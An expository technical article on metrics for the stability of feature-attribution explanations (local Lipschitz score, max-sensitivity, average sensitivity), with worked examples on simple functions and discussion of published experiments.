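# Measuring the Stability of Feature-Attribution Explanations: Lipschitz Scores, Similarity-Weighted Differences and Maximum Sensitivity

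## What is compared when explanations at nearby inputs are compared

A feature-attribution explanation gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its contribution to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue counts against the diagnosis. A doctor reading these scores will tend to assume that another patient with almost the same record would get almost the same scores. That assumption can be wrong even when the model's predictions for the two patients are nearly identical, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much explanations differ between similar inputs.

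A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features. If the model chooses among several classes, $f(x)$ is its score for one of them. An attribution is a vector of $d$ real numbers, one per feature. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes each entry as the signed contribution of its feature to the prediction. When the model and the settings of the explanation method are fixed, the method defines an explanation function $E$ that takes an input $x$ and returns its attribution $E(x)$. Stability concerns how much $E(x)$ changes when $x$ changes a little.

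The neighbourhood of $x$ is the set of inputs that count as near it, usually a ball containing every point within some radius $r$. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) also uses a second kind, which contains only the data points within $r$ of $x$. This second kind was needed for the COMPAS criminal-justice data, whose features are categories and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

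The single-feature model $f(x) = x^3$ illustrates most of what follows. Its attribution here is the gradient, $E(x) = 3x^2$. The attribution is 3 at $x = 1$ and 3.63 at $x = 1.1$, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the explanation by 0.63. Both attributions are correct, since each is the slope of the curve at its own point.

### Five ways to produce an attribution

The gradient method takes the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to each feature, or sometimes its absolute value. It needs one backward pass through a neural network and describes how the model's output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input at $x$.

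*SmoothGrad* (2017) adds Gaussian noise to the input $x$ many times, takes the same gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. Averaging the gradients with their signs over the full noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, as Sarpong and Commey show under mild conditions. For the cubic, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$. The noise raises both attributions by the same amount, so the change between $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$ is still 0.63. Blurring removes small ripples from a function but does not flatten a broad curve like this one.

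Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, collect the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply by the distance that each feature has travelled:

$$E_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

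The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the cubic with baseline 0, the single score must therefore be $x^3$, which is 1 at $x = 1$ and 1.331 at $x = 1.1$.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no gradients. It makes random variants of the input by switching off words of a text or patches of an image, queries the model on each variant, and gives more weight to variants close to the original. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results and uses those coefficients as the attribution.

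*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the features as players. The score for feature $i$ is the change in the prediction when that feature is added to the input, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. Exact computation generally takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey call infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most implementations sample (tree models are an exception, with a fast exact algorithm). The user also has to choose how to represent an absent feature. If 0 is used, SHAP gives the cubic the same score as Integrated Gradients does, because with one feature there is only one order.

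So the same model and the same two inputs yield a change of 0.63 under one method and 0.331 under another. The two figures are in different units, because a gradient is output per unit of input, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide up the output itself. They therefore don't show that one method is twice as stable as the other.

### Why nearby explanations should agree

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for wanting similar explanations at similar inputs. First, an explanation that is meant to be valid around a point, and not only at it, should stay roughly constant there, whatever form it takes. Second, people may want to use the explanation as a simple substitute for the model to make predictions near $x$, and a stable explanation allows this at least within a small neighbourhood.

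The cubic illustrates the argument from use. The gradient at $x = 1$ gives the substitute $1 + 3(x - 1)$. At $x = 1.1$ the substitute predicts 1.3 and the model returns 1.331, which is close enough for most purposes. At $x = 2$ the substitute predicts 4 and the model returns 8. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ the gradient rises from 3 to 12. The curvature of $f$ causes both the substitute's error and the change in the attribution.

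The argument from validity applies only to an explanation that somebody reads as a description of a region. A derivative, strictly, describes one point, but in practice people read explanations more broadly. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of the mathematical definitions in this field, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue for stability because users assume that an explanation carries over to inputs they perceive as similar, and can make a bad decision when it does not. The review also warns that an attacker who can alter a medical image imperceptibly might leave the diagnosis intact but steer the highlighted pixels away from a tumour.

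How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede. They imagine an image classifier that relies on the object and, for some inputs, also on background noise. An engineer debugging the classifier wants the explanation to include the noisy pixels, because they influenced the output. Someone who wants to understand the object in the picture needs the features that the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that this second reader may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

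### Other reasons for an attribution to change

The model's sensitivity is easily mistaken for instability of the explanation. Model sensitivity is the change in $f(x)$ when $x$ changes; explanation sensitivity is the change in $E(x)$. Subhash and colleagues stress that either can exceed the other. Suppose the explanation is the gradient. The output of $f(x) = 100x$ changes quickly, but its gradient is 100 everywhere. The output of $f(x) = 0.001\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.001 of zero, while its gradient, $\cos(1000x)$, goes from 1 to −1 over an input distance of about 0.003.

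Real networks can behave somewhat like the ripple function. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter an image classifier's gradient explanation as much as possible. The altered photograph looks the same to the eye, and the classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanation changed markedly. The steady prediction doesn't establish whether the explanation method or the model caused the change. In the ripple function, the gradient correctly gives the model's slope at every point. They also found that LIME and SHAP were fairly steady on a linear classifier but erratic between neighbouring points on a small neural network. Some of that extra variation may accurately reflect a more curved function, but we can't tell how much from the comparison alone.

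Attributions can also change between runs on the identical input, because LIME draws random variants, SmoothGrad draws random noise, and most SHAP implementations draw random feature orders or subsets. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. If each input gets a fresh set of random draws, the difference between $E(x)$ and $E(x')$ mixes the effect of the input with the effect of the draws. Repeating the explanation at $x$ shows how large the effect of the draws is. Using more samples reduces this effect, but will not remove the 0.63 in the cubic. According to Sarpong and Commey, the variance of a SHAP estimate from $M$ random feature orders falls in proportion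 to $1/M$.

The third confusion is with tests that change the model and keep the input the same. Subhash and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 in which Adebayo and co-workers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the attributions before and after. A large change is desirable in this test, unlike in tests that compare nearby inputs, because an explanation that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can hardly depend on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method for image networks, did badly on this test.

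The explanation method's settings should also be held fixed, because changing them can change the explanation even when the input and the model stay the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where Integrated Gradients returns $(½, ½)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the baseline $(1, 0)$.

### One idea under several names, and one name for several ideas

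The literature has no standard term for this property. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "robustness" and "local stability". Subhash and colleagues classify it under robustness and sensitivity, and note that some papers have called it fidelity. Sensitivity here is the opposite of stability, so a low value is good. "Continuity" also appears as a synonym, although in mathematics it is a weaker condition: a continuous $E$ has no jumps, but it can change arbitrarily steeply. Sarpong and Commey therefore list continuity and Lipschitz stability, which limits the rate of change, as separate axioms.

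The word "sensitivity" has an unrelated meaning in the work on Integrated Gradients. There it is an axiom requiring that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature receives a non-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the gradient violates this axiom, using a function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input 2, the prediction changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 and satisfies the axiom. Both methods are perfectly stable near $x = 2$, because each gives the same score at every neighbouring point. Whether a method satisfies the sensitivity axiom therefore does not show how sensitive its explanations are to small input changes.

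"Stability" has a second meaning that is harder to spot because it also concerns feature attributions and involves Lipschitz constants. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) turn the scores into a yes-or-no selection of features, typically the top quarter, and mask the rest of the input. They call the explanation stable if the model's predicted class stays the same no matter which masked features are restored. In one of their examples, an image model classifies the selected parts of a picture as a goldfish with 95.86% confidence, but as an axolotl with 55.14% confidence when one more patch, 28 pixels square, is restored. Checking every possible addition is infeasible for large inputs, so they also define a version limited to at most $r$ additional features. They obtain guarantees for this version through multiplicative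 smoothing, which averages the model's output over randomly masked inputs.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the all-or-nothing condition. It defines soft stability as the share of additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. Sampling additions at random gives an estimate of this share.

Both papers run the explanation method once, on a fixed input, and compare predictions. The scores in the following sections require running the method again on a nearby input and comparing the attributions. These two kinds of stability can occur separately. Jin and colleagues show an image for which LIME and SHAP select largely the same features but have quite different rates of soft stability. Conversely, a method might select different features at neighbouring inputs even though each selection is sufficient to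 hold the prediction in place.

### What a measurement has to settle

Even for the cubic, the stability of the gradient at $x = 1$ depends on the formula chosen to measure it. The formula might measure the largest change in the neighbourhood, the largest change per unit of input distance, or an average. The result depends just as much on the neighbourhood. The attribution ranges from 2.43 to 3.63 within 0.1 of $x = 1$, and from 0 to 12 within 1 of it. Some formulas replace the neighbourhood's fixed boundary with a similarity kernel, a function that gives close pairs of inputs more weight than distant ones.

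With more than one feature, we also have to choose how to measure the distance between attributions. The Euclidean distance between $(0.50, 0.49, 0.01)$ and $(0.49, 0.50, 0.01)$ is about 0.014, which looks negligible, but a user who reads only the top feature gets a different answer from each. Subhash and colleagues list rank correlations and the overlap between the top $k$ features among the alternatives.

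One can work out the cubic by hand, but for a real model every comparison means running the explanation method again. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that one LIME explanation for a large image network took around ten minutes. An estimator that searches for the worst neighbour can therefore try only a few inputs, and its result depends on which ones it tries.

The last requirement is a check on faithfulness, meaning how accurately the attribution reflects what the model computes, because making an attribution more stable can make it less faithful. A method that returned 3 for every input would get a perfect stability score on $f(x) = x^3$ under any of these formulas, but 3 is the correct gradient only at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$.

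## Measuring explanation change per unit of input distance

Dividing the change in an attribution by the distance between the two inputs gives a rate of change, like the slope of a curve. Lipschitz continuity is the standard way to put a ceiling on such rates. An explanation function $E$ is globally Lipschitz continuous if one number $L$ satisfies

$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs, where the double bars denote Euclidean length. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $E$. Sarpong and Commey state their stability axiom in this form and require only that some finite $L$ exists.

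The gradient explanation of the cubic, $E(x) = 3x^2$, fails this axiom. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input is $3|x + x'|$, which has no upper bound when the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Restricting the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 gives a constant of 6, and extending the interval to 10 raises it to 60. The larger constant is irrelevant to someone who wants an explanation at $x = 1$.

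Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rejected the global form because they saw no reason to expect uniform explanations at very distant inputs. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the global condition already allows explanations to differ by up to $L$ times the distance between inputs. Their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), adds that real data often lie on irregular, low-dimensional surfaces inside the input space, so a uniform bound may be too restrictive. This second reason is closer to the real difficulty. For a differentiable map, the smallest global constant is the supremum, over all points, of the norm of the matrix of derivatives (*Unrolled gradients in disguise*, 2026). The steepest point in the whole input space therefore sets the constant, even if no real input comes near it.

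In the local version each input has its own constant. $E$ is locally Lipschitz if for every $x$ there are a radius $\delta > 0$ and a number $L$ such that $\|E(x') - E(x)\| \le L\|x' - x\|$ whenever $x'$ is within $\delta$ of $x$. To turn this into a measurement, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola fix a radius $r$ and look for the worst neighbour:

$$L_r(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

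This is the local Lipschitz score. Both 2018 papers print "argmax" where the formula above has "max". The argmax is the neighbour with the largest ratio, but both papers plot the score as a number, so the intended meaning is plainly the ratio itself. Subhash and colleagues write "max", and so does *There is More to Attention* (2025), a paper on image transformers that calls the score LIP. Strictly, "max" should be "supremum", because the ratio may approach an upper limit as $x'$ approaches $x$ without ever reaching it. The score is still in regular use. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports it for six network architectures, alongside two other stability measures.

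For the cubic at $x = 1$, take a neighbour $x' = 1 + h$. The gradient attribution changes by $6h + 3h^2$, so the ratio is $|6 + 3h|$. With $r = 0.1$, the ratio rises from 5.7 at the left end of the neighbourhood to 6.3 at the right end, so the score is 6.3. The score is 9 at $r = 1$ and 6.03 at $r = 0.01$, and it tends to 6 as $r$ shrinks. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 scores 3.31 at $r = 0.1$, and its score tends to 3 as $r$ shrinks.

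Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the score as unitless, which is true only if attributions and inputs have the same units. Suppose that $x$ in the cubic is a length in metres and we convert it to centimetres. The gradient's score falls by a factor of 10,000 and that of Integrated Gradients by a factor of 100, though the model and the explanations are the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also say that no value of the score is ideal in itself and that they use it only to compare methods. In this example, even that comparison depends on the unit of length, because the two scores fall by different factors.

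### Taking the maximum over real data points

The ball around $x$ contains inputs that may never occur. If a dataset records a person's height both in centimetres and in inches, almost every point of a ball around a real record has two heights that contradict each other. An explanation could change wildly at such points without any user ever seeing it. For such data, and for categorical features like those in COMPAS, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose a second score, which takes the same maximum over the members of a finite sample $X$:

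$$\tilde L_r(x) = \max_{\substack{x' \in X \\ 0 < \|x' - x\| \le r}} \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

Computing this score takes one attribution per data point and some division, with no search. They call it the weaker notion, and it can never exceed the first score at the same radius, because every data point within $r$ is also in the ball. In the cubic example, if the data points near $x = 1$ are 0.92 and 1.05, the ratios are 5.76 and 6.15, so the score is 6.15 instead of 6.3. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses this version on test data and calls it discrete local Lipschitz continuity.

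A record with no neighbour within $r$ has no score, so an average over the dataset leaves out isolated records, which may well be the ones whose explanations should be trusted least. The calculation must also exclude identical records, since the distance between them is zero. The COMPAS data contain such duplicates, and in the companion paper Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe removing records whose label disagreed with at least 80% of otherwise identical ones. The effect of the radius also depends on how categories are coded. If each yes-or-no feature is coded as 0 or 1, two records that differ in one of them are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 leaves only neighbours that agree on every category and differ slightly in a numerical feature such as the number of prior offences.

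### The limit at small radius

When $E$ is differentiable, the score has a simple limit. The Jacobian of $E$ at $x$, written $J$, is the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of the $i$-th attribution score with respect to the $j$-th feature. For a short step $h$,

$$E(x + h) \approx E(x) + Jh .$$

The step is $h = tu$, where $t$ is its length and $u$ is a unit vector in its direction. The length cancels from the ratio, which tends to $\|Ju\|$ as $t$ goes to zero. Maximising over all $u$ gives the operator norm of $J$, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Subhash and colleagues note that this limit makes the score easy to approximate at small radii.

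If the attribution is the gradient of the model $f$, its Jacobian is the Hessian of $f$, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian of a smooth function is symmetric, so its operator norm is its largest absolute eigenvalue. For the cubic, this is $|f''(1)| = 6$. The two-feature function $f(x_1, x_2) = 5x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$ has gradient $(10x_1, x_2)$ and a Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and 1. Its score is 10 at every point and every radius, but a test that changed only the second feature would give 1.

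The limit describes a single point, and the Jacobian may be larger elsewhere in a ball of finite size. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use a lemma that equates the Lipschitz constant on a ball with the largest operator norm of the Jacobian anywhere in it. For the cubic with $r = 0.1$, that constant is $6 \times 1.1 = 6.6$. The score is only 6.3 because it compares each neighbour with $x$ alone, while the Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs in the ball. The score therefore lies between the Jacobian's norm at $x$, which is 6 here, and the largest norm in the ball, which is 6.6.

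Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the score of a gradient explanation is at most proportional to the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the model, which would mean that a model whose output changes slowly has stable gradients. Their proof establishes that two gradients in the ball differ by at most $2L$ in total. Dividing by distance gives the bound $2L / \|x - x^*\|$ on the score, where $x^*$ is the worst neighbour, and this bound grows without limit as $x^*$ approaches $x$. A model whose output changes slowly can therefore still have unstable gradients. For example, the slope of the ripple function $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, but its gradient, $\cos(1000x)$, changes at a rate of up to 1000.

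The curvature of the model is therefore the quantity to control. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the training loss. They then attacked 500 images, looking for small changes that would disturb the attributions. One measure of the damage was cosine distance, which compares the directions of two attribution vectors and ignores their lengths. For gradient attributions, the penalty reduced the aggregate distance from 0.70 to 0.45 under one attack and from 0.72 to 0.41 under another. A different training method, which directly penalises changes in Integrated Gradients, reduced the distance to 0.12 and 0.03, but its classifier was right on only 49.5% of images, against 81.2% with the curvature penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit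 Regularization* (2026) later used the same quantity, tying the worst-case change in attribution to the largest curvature, which the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue bounds.

The Hessian is an unreliable shortcut to the score for networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. Such a network is piecewise linear before its final softmax, so the Hessian of its pre-softmax output is zero at almost every input, even though the score over a ball grows without limit as $x$ approaches a kink between two pieces.

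### The experiments of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied their scores to seven explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer) and occlusion (which covers part of the input and records the change in the prediction). They set $r = 0.1$ throughout. They used Bayesian optimisation to search for the worst neighbour, with 200 evaluations of the explanation, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP.

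The first tests used random forests on tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. A random forest has no useful gradients, so these tests compared only LIME and SHAP. The number of test points per dataset is 200 in the paper's text but 100 in the caption of the results. In the Boston housing data, the search found two nearly identical inputs with considerably different explanations. The COMPAS test used logistic regression and the data-point score on a test set of about 600 people.

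On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they first added Gaussian noise to a digit three times, without any search. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion varied dramatically. They then ran the search on 100 test digits, where small changes affected every method, LIME most of all. They attribute this to LIME scoring whole patches of the image and giving most of them zero. ImageNet photographs were too large for dataset-wide figures, so they ran the search on only a few, including the bull mastiff whose explanation changed while its class probability held steady.

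They concluded that most current methods were not robust, and that model-agnostic methods based on perturbing the input were more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. They call the second finding unsurprising, but several details of the measurement affect how well the scores support that finding.

The smaller evaluation budget for LIME and SHAP favours those methods, because a poorer search can only make an explanation look more stable. Random sampling makes them look less stable. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.01 because of their random draws, this adds up to 0.1 to the ratio at a distance of 0.1, and up to 10 at a distance of 0.001. A search for the largest ratio will therefore favour very close neighbours, where the ratio mostly reflects the random draws. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran LIME and SHAP with 100 samples per explanation, which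 is few for an image. Occlusion is better evidence for the finding, since it uses no random sampling and its explanations still changed dramatically under plain noise.

The published values also do not quite match the formula. The formula uses a Euclidean ball, but the search ran over a box in which every feature could move by up to 0.1, because a box is easier to optimise over. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the corners of its box are 2.8 from the centre, and the worst neighbours may be far outside the ball. This matters little when comparing methods that share the box, but these values are not comparable with values computed on a true ball.

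The random forests raise a different problem because their output jumps where an input crosses a threshold in one of their trees. SHAP attributions must add up to the prediction minus a fixed reference, so when the prediction jumps by $\Delta f$, their sum must also change by $\Delta f$. The Euclidean change in a vector of $d$ attributions is then at least $|\Delta f| / \sqrt d$. For example, if a forest has four features and its output rises by 0.1 at a threshold 0.001 away from $x$, the attribution vector must change by at least 0.05. This makes the Lipschitz score about 50 or more, even if the SHAP values are exact. Some of the instability in the UCI results must therefore come from the models, but we can't determine how much from the published figures.

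### What a bound guarantees and what it rules out

Instead of reporting the score, one can demand that it stay below a threshold $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues define an attribution method as locally robust at $x$ if

$$\|E(x') - E(x)\| \le \lambda \|x' - x\| \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x,$$

which is the same as $L_r(x) \le \lambda$. Subhash and colleagues list this condition as Lipschitz local stability. For the cubic it holds with $\lambda = 6.3$, so an input 0.01 away from $x = 1$ can change the attribution by 0.063 at most. The closer the neighbour, the closer its explanation must be, which means that $E$ is continuous at $x$. Elsewhere in the ball it may still jump. Two inputs on either side of 1.05 could, as far as the bound goes, have attributions 0.63 apart, one higher than $E(1)$ and the other lower.

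To exclude that, the inequality must hold for every pair of inputs in the ball. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses this stronger form for gradient explanations and concludes that the gradient at $x$, together with the radius and the bound, narrows down which functions the model could be more than the prediction at $x$ does. The cubic gives an idea of how much. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance from $x$, a standard calculation shows that the linear approximation at $x$ is off by at most $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x' - x\|^2$. At $x' = 1.1$ that is $3.15 \times 0.01 = 0.0315$, and the actual error is 0.031. So for gradients, a small score means that the explanation gives a local approximation of the model, which is what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted from a stable explanation. The calculation relies on the attribution being the model's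 true slope, so a small score for another kind of attribution doesn't guarantee such an approximation.

A bound also prevents the explanation from changing abruptly where the model does. Consider $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-1000x})$, which climbs from below 0.01 to above 0.99 between $x = -0.005$ and $x = 0.005$. Its gradient is very large inside that strip and close to zero outside it, and the rate at which the gradient changes reaches about 96,000. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a global Lipschitz constant of at most $2F/\sigma^2$. (The theorem does not cover the cubic, whose output is unbounded, and there SmoothGrad changed nothing.) With $F = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 200, and the true constant for this model is about 24. But SmoothGrad spreads the step over a wide region.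 At $x = 0.1$, where the model is flat, it returns an attribution of about 2.4, which a reader could take to mean that the model is sensitive there.

The conflict is sharper for a method that satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline value. Reversing the argument about random forests shows that if the attributions change by at most $\lambda$ per unit of input distance, the model's output can change by at most $\sqrt d\,\lambda$ per unit. No finite $\lambda$ can therefore hold where the prediction jumps. Either the model has to be smooth, or the method has to be one without completeness, or the user has to accept unstable explanations where the decision changes, which is often where people want an explanation.

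Subhash and colleagues raise a related objection, that bounding the score makes the explanation insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that alter the prediction. "Insensitive" is too strong when $\lambda$ is large, because the bound then only limits how fast the explanation can change. Subhash and colleagues instead propose maximising stability subject to a constraint on faithfulness. Local Surrogate Stability, a 2023 proposal described in *There is More to Attention*, includes the model's behaviour in the measure. It builds a simple stand-in model from the explanation and penalises explanations that change when the model's behaviour does not, so an attribution that switches at the same point as the prediction is not penalised.

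## Measuring the largest change in a neighbourhood

Suppose an instrument measures an input to within 0.1, and someone wants to know how much that error could change the explanation. The local Lipschitz score gives a rate, which they would still have to multiply by a distance. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and take the largest change itself:

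$$S_r(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\| .$$

They call this max-sensitivity. For the gradient of the cubic at $x = 1$ with $r = 0.1$, it is 0.63, which is the change at $x' = 1.1$.

Max-sensitivity has the same units as the attribution, which makes it less dependent on the units of the input. If we again convert the cubic's input and the radius from metres to centimetres, the Integrated Gradients score stays at 0.331 and the gradient's score falls by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

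A short argument connects the two scores. For any neighbour $x'$, the change in the attribution equals the ratio of change to distance, multiplied by the distance. The ratio is at most $L_r(x)$ and the distance is at most $r$, so

$$S_r(x) \le r\,L_r(x).$$

For the cubic, both sides are 0.63 because the neighbour with the largest ratio lies at the edge of the neighbourhood. If that neighbour lies closer to $x$, the right-hand side can be much larger than the left. No similar inequality holds in the other direction, so a small max-sensitivity does not bound the Lipschitz score.

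For gradient explanations, Yeh and colleagues also derive a limit from the model's curvature. If the norm of the Hessian is at most $H$ throughout the ball, max-sensitivity is at most $Hr$, which gives 0.66 for the cubic. They give a second limit for networks of softplus units, which output $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth approximation of ReLU. This limit is $r$ multiplied, for each layer, by a quarter of the squared norm of the layer's weight matrix. It holds for one layer but fails for two, though the Hessian limit is unaffected. With two layers, a single unit per layer and all weights equal to 1, the network computes $\log(2 + e^x)$. The second limit on the gradient's change is then 0.006 when $r = 0.1$, but at $x = \log 2$ the gradient changes by 0.025.

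### Gradients that jump

Yeh and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the explanation without dividing it by the distance between the inputs, mainly because random sampling can estimate the undivided change robustly. The ratio can become arbitrarily large near the kinks of a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps.

The smallest such network is $f(x) = \max(0, x)$. Its gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. At $x = -0.001$, the nearest inputs with the other gradient are 0.001 away, so the Lipschitz score is 1000. At $x = -0.000001$, it is a million. The attribution changes by 1 in both cases. A larger ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient takes finitely many values and the largest difference between them is finite. More generally, max-sensitivity is finite for any explanation method whose scores are bounded.

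The difference matters most when researchers average a score over a test set. If the inputs to $\max(0, x)$ are uniform between −1 and 1 and $r = 0.1$, an input at a distance $t$ of less than 0.1 from zero has a Lipschitz score of $1/t$, and the mean of $1/t$ over such inputs is infinite. The mean over a finite test set is finite, but the input closest to the kink at zero may account for most of it, and adding more inputs tends to raise it. The mean max-sensitivity is 0.1, because max-sensitivity is 1 for the one input in ten that is within 0.1 of the kink and 0 for the rest.

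A two-feature example in the appendix of the same paper shows what a jump means for a reader. The function depends on features $a$ and $b$. Where $a > b$, it rises with $a$ alone in some diagonal strips and with $b$ alone in the strips between them. At $(20, 11.9)$ its value is 16 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(20, 12.1)$ its value is 16.1 and its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The prediction barely changes between these points, but the attribution shifts entirely from $a$ to $b$. The two gradients are $\sqrt 2$ (about 1.41) apart, and this is the max-sensitivity at $(20, 11.9)$ for any radius that reaches the next strip. That strip is about 0.07 away, so the Lipschitz score is 20.

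### Averaging over the neighbourhood

Both scores depend on a single neighbour, the worst one. Subhash and colleagues object that an explanation may vary smoothly everywhere except at a few isolated points, and those points then determine the maximum. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, therefore define average sensitivity alongside the maximum. In the simplified form that Subhash and colleagues give, it is

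$$A(x) = \int \|E(x') - E(x)\|\; p(x')\, dx',$$

where $p$ is a probability density for inputs around $x$. If $p$ is uniform over the ball of radius $r$, then $A(x)$ is the plain mean of the changes in the ball. It can't exceed the largest of them, so $A(x) \le S_r(x) \le r\,L_r(x)$.

The original definition by Bhatt and colleagues uses a narrower neighbourhood for both the maximum and the average. It includes only members of the dataset that lie within $r$ of $x$ and for which the model returns the same output as at $x$, because they want explanations to be similar when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. For a classifier that returns a class label, the output condition removes neighbours across the decision boundary, where a faithful explanation may have to change.

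For a model that returns a number, the condition is too strict. No other input gives the cubic the same output as $x = 1$, so the neighbourhood contains only $x$ itself and every explanation method scores 0. An isolated record in the dataset also gets a perfect score of 0, because its only neighbour is itself, at distance zero. The data-point version of the Lipschitz score at least leaves such a record without a score. The definition of the average does not rescale $p$ after removing neighbours. If half of the probability lies on inputs with a different output, those inputs contribute nothing and the score is lower than the mean change among the remaining neighbours.

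Bhatt and colleagues also prove that if two explanation methods are blended by taking a weighted average of their attributions, the blend's average sensitivity is at most the same weighted average of the two methods' scores. The same triangle inequality gives this bound for max-sensitivity. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the blend is at most as sensitive as either method alone, but this doesn't follow for arbitrary weights. For example, an equal blend of a constant explanation, which scores 0, and a method that scores 1 has a score of 0.5. The conclusion does hold when one chooses the weights to minimise the score, because one can always put all the weight on the less sensitive method.

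### Four attributions compared

The table shows all three scores for one-feature models, with $r = 0.1$. For the average, inputs are distributed uniformly between $x - 0.1$ and $x + 0.1$.

| Attribution | Local Lipschitz score | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $x^3$ at $x = 1$ | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Gradient of $10x^2$ at any $x$ | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of $\max(0, x)$ at $x = -0.001$ | 1000 | 1 | 0.495 |
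| Gradient of $\max(0, x)$ at $x = -0.09$ | 11.1 | 1 | 0.05 |

For the cubic, the attribution changes by $6h + 3h^2$ at the neighbour $1 + h$ and by $6h - 3h^2$ at $1 - h$. The mean of the two is $6h$, and $h$ averages 0.05, so the average change is 0.30. The gradient of $10x^2$ is $20x$, so its average change is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$. For the ReLU function at −0.001, the attribution changes by 1 on a stretch of length 0.099 in an interval of length 0.2, so the average change is 0.495. At −0.09 the stretch has length 0.01, and the average is 0.05.

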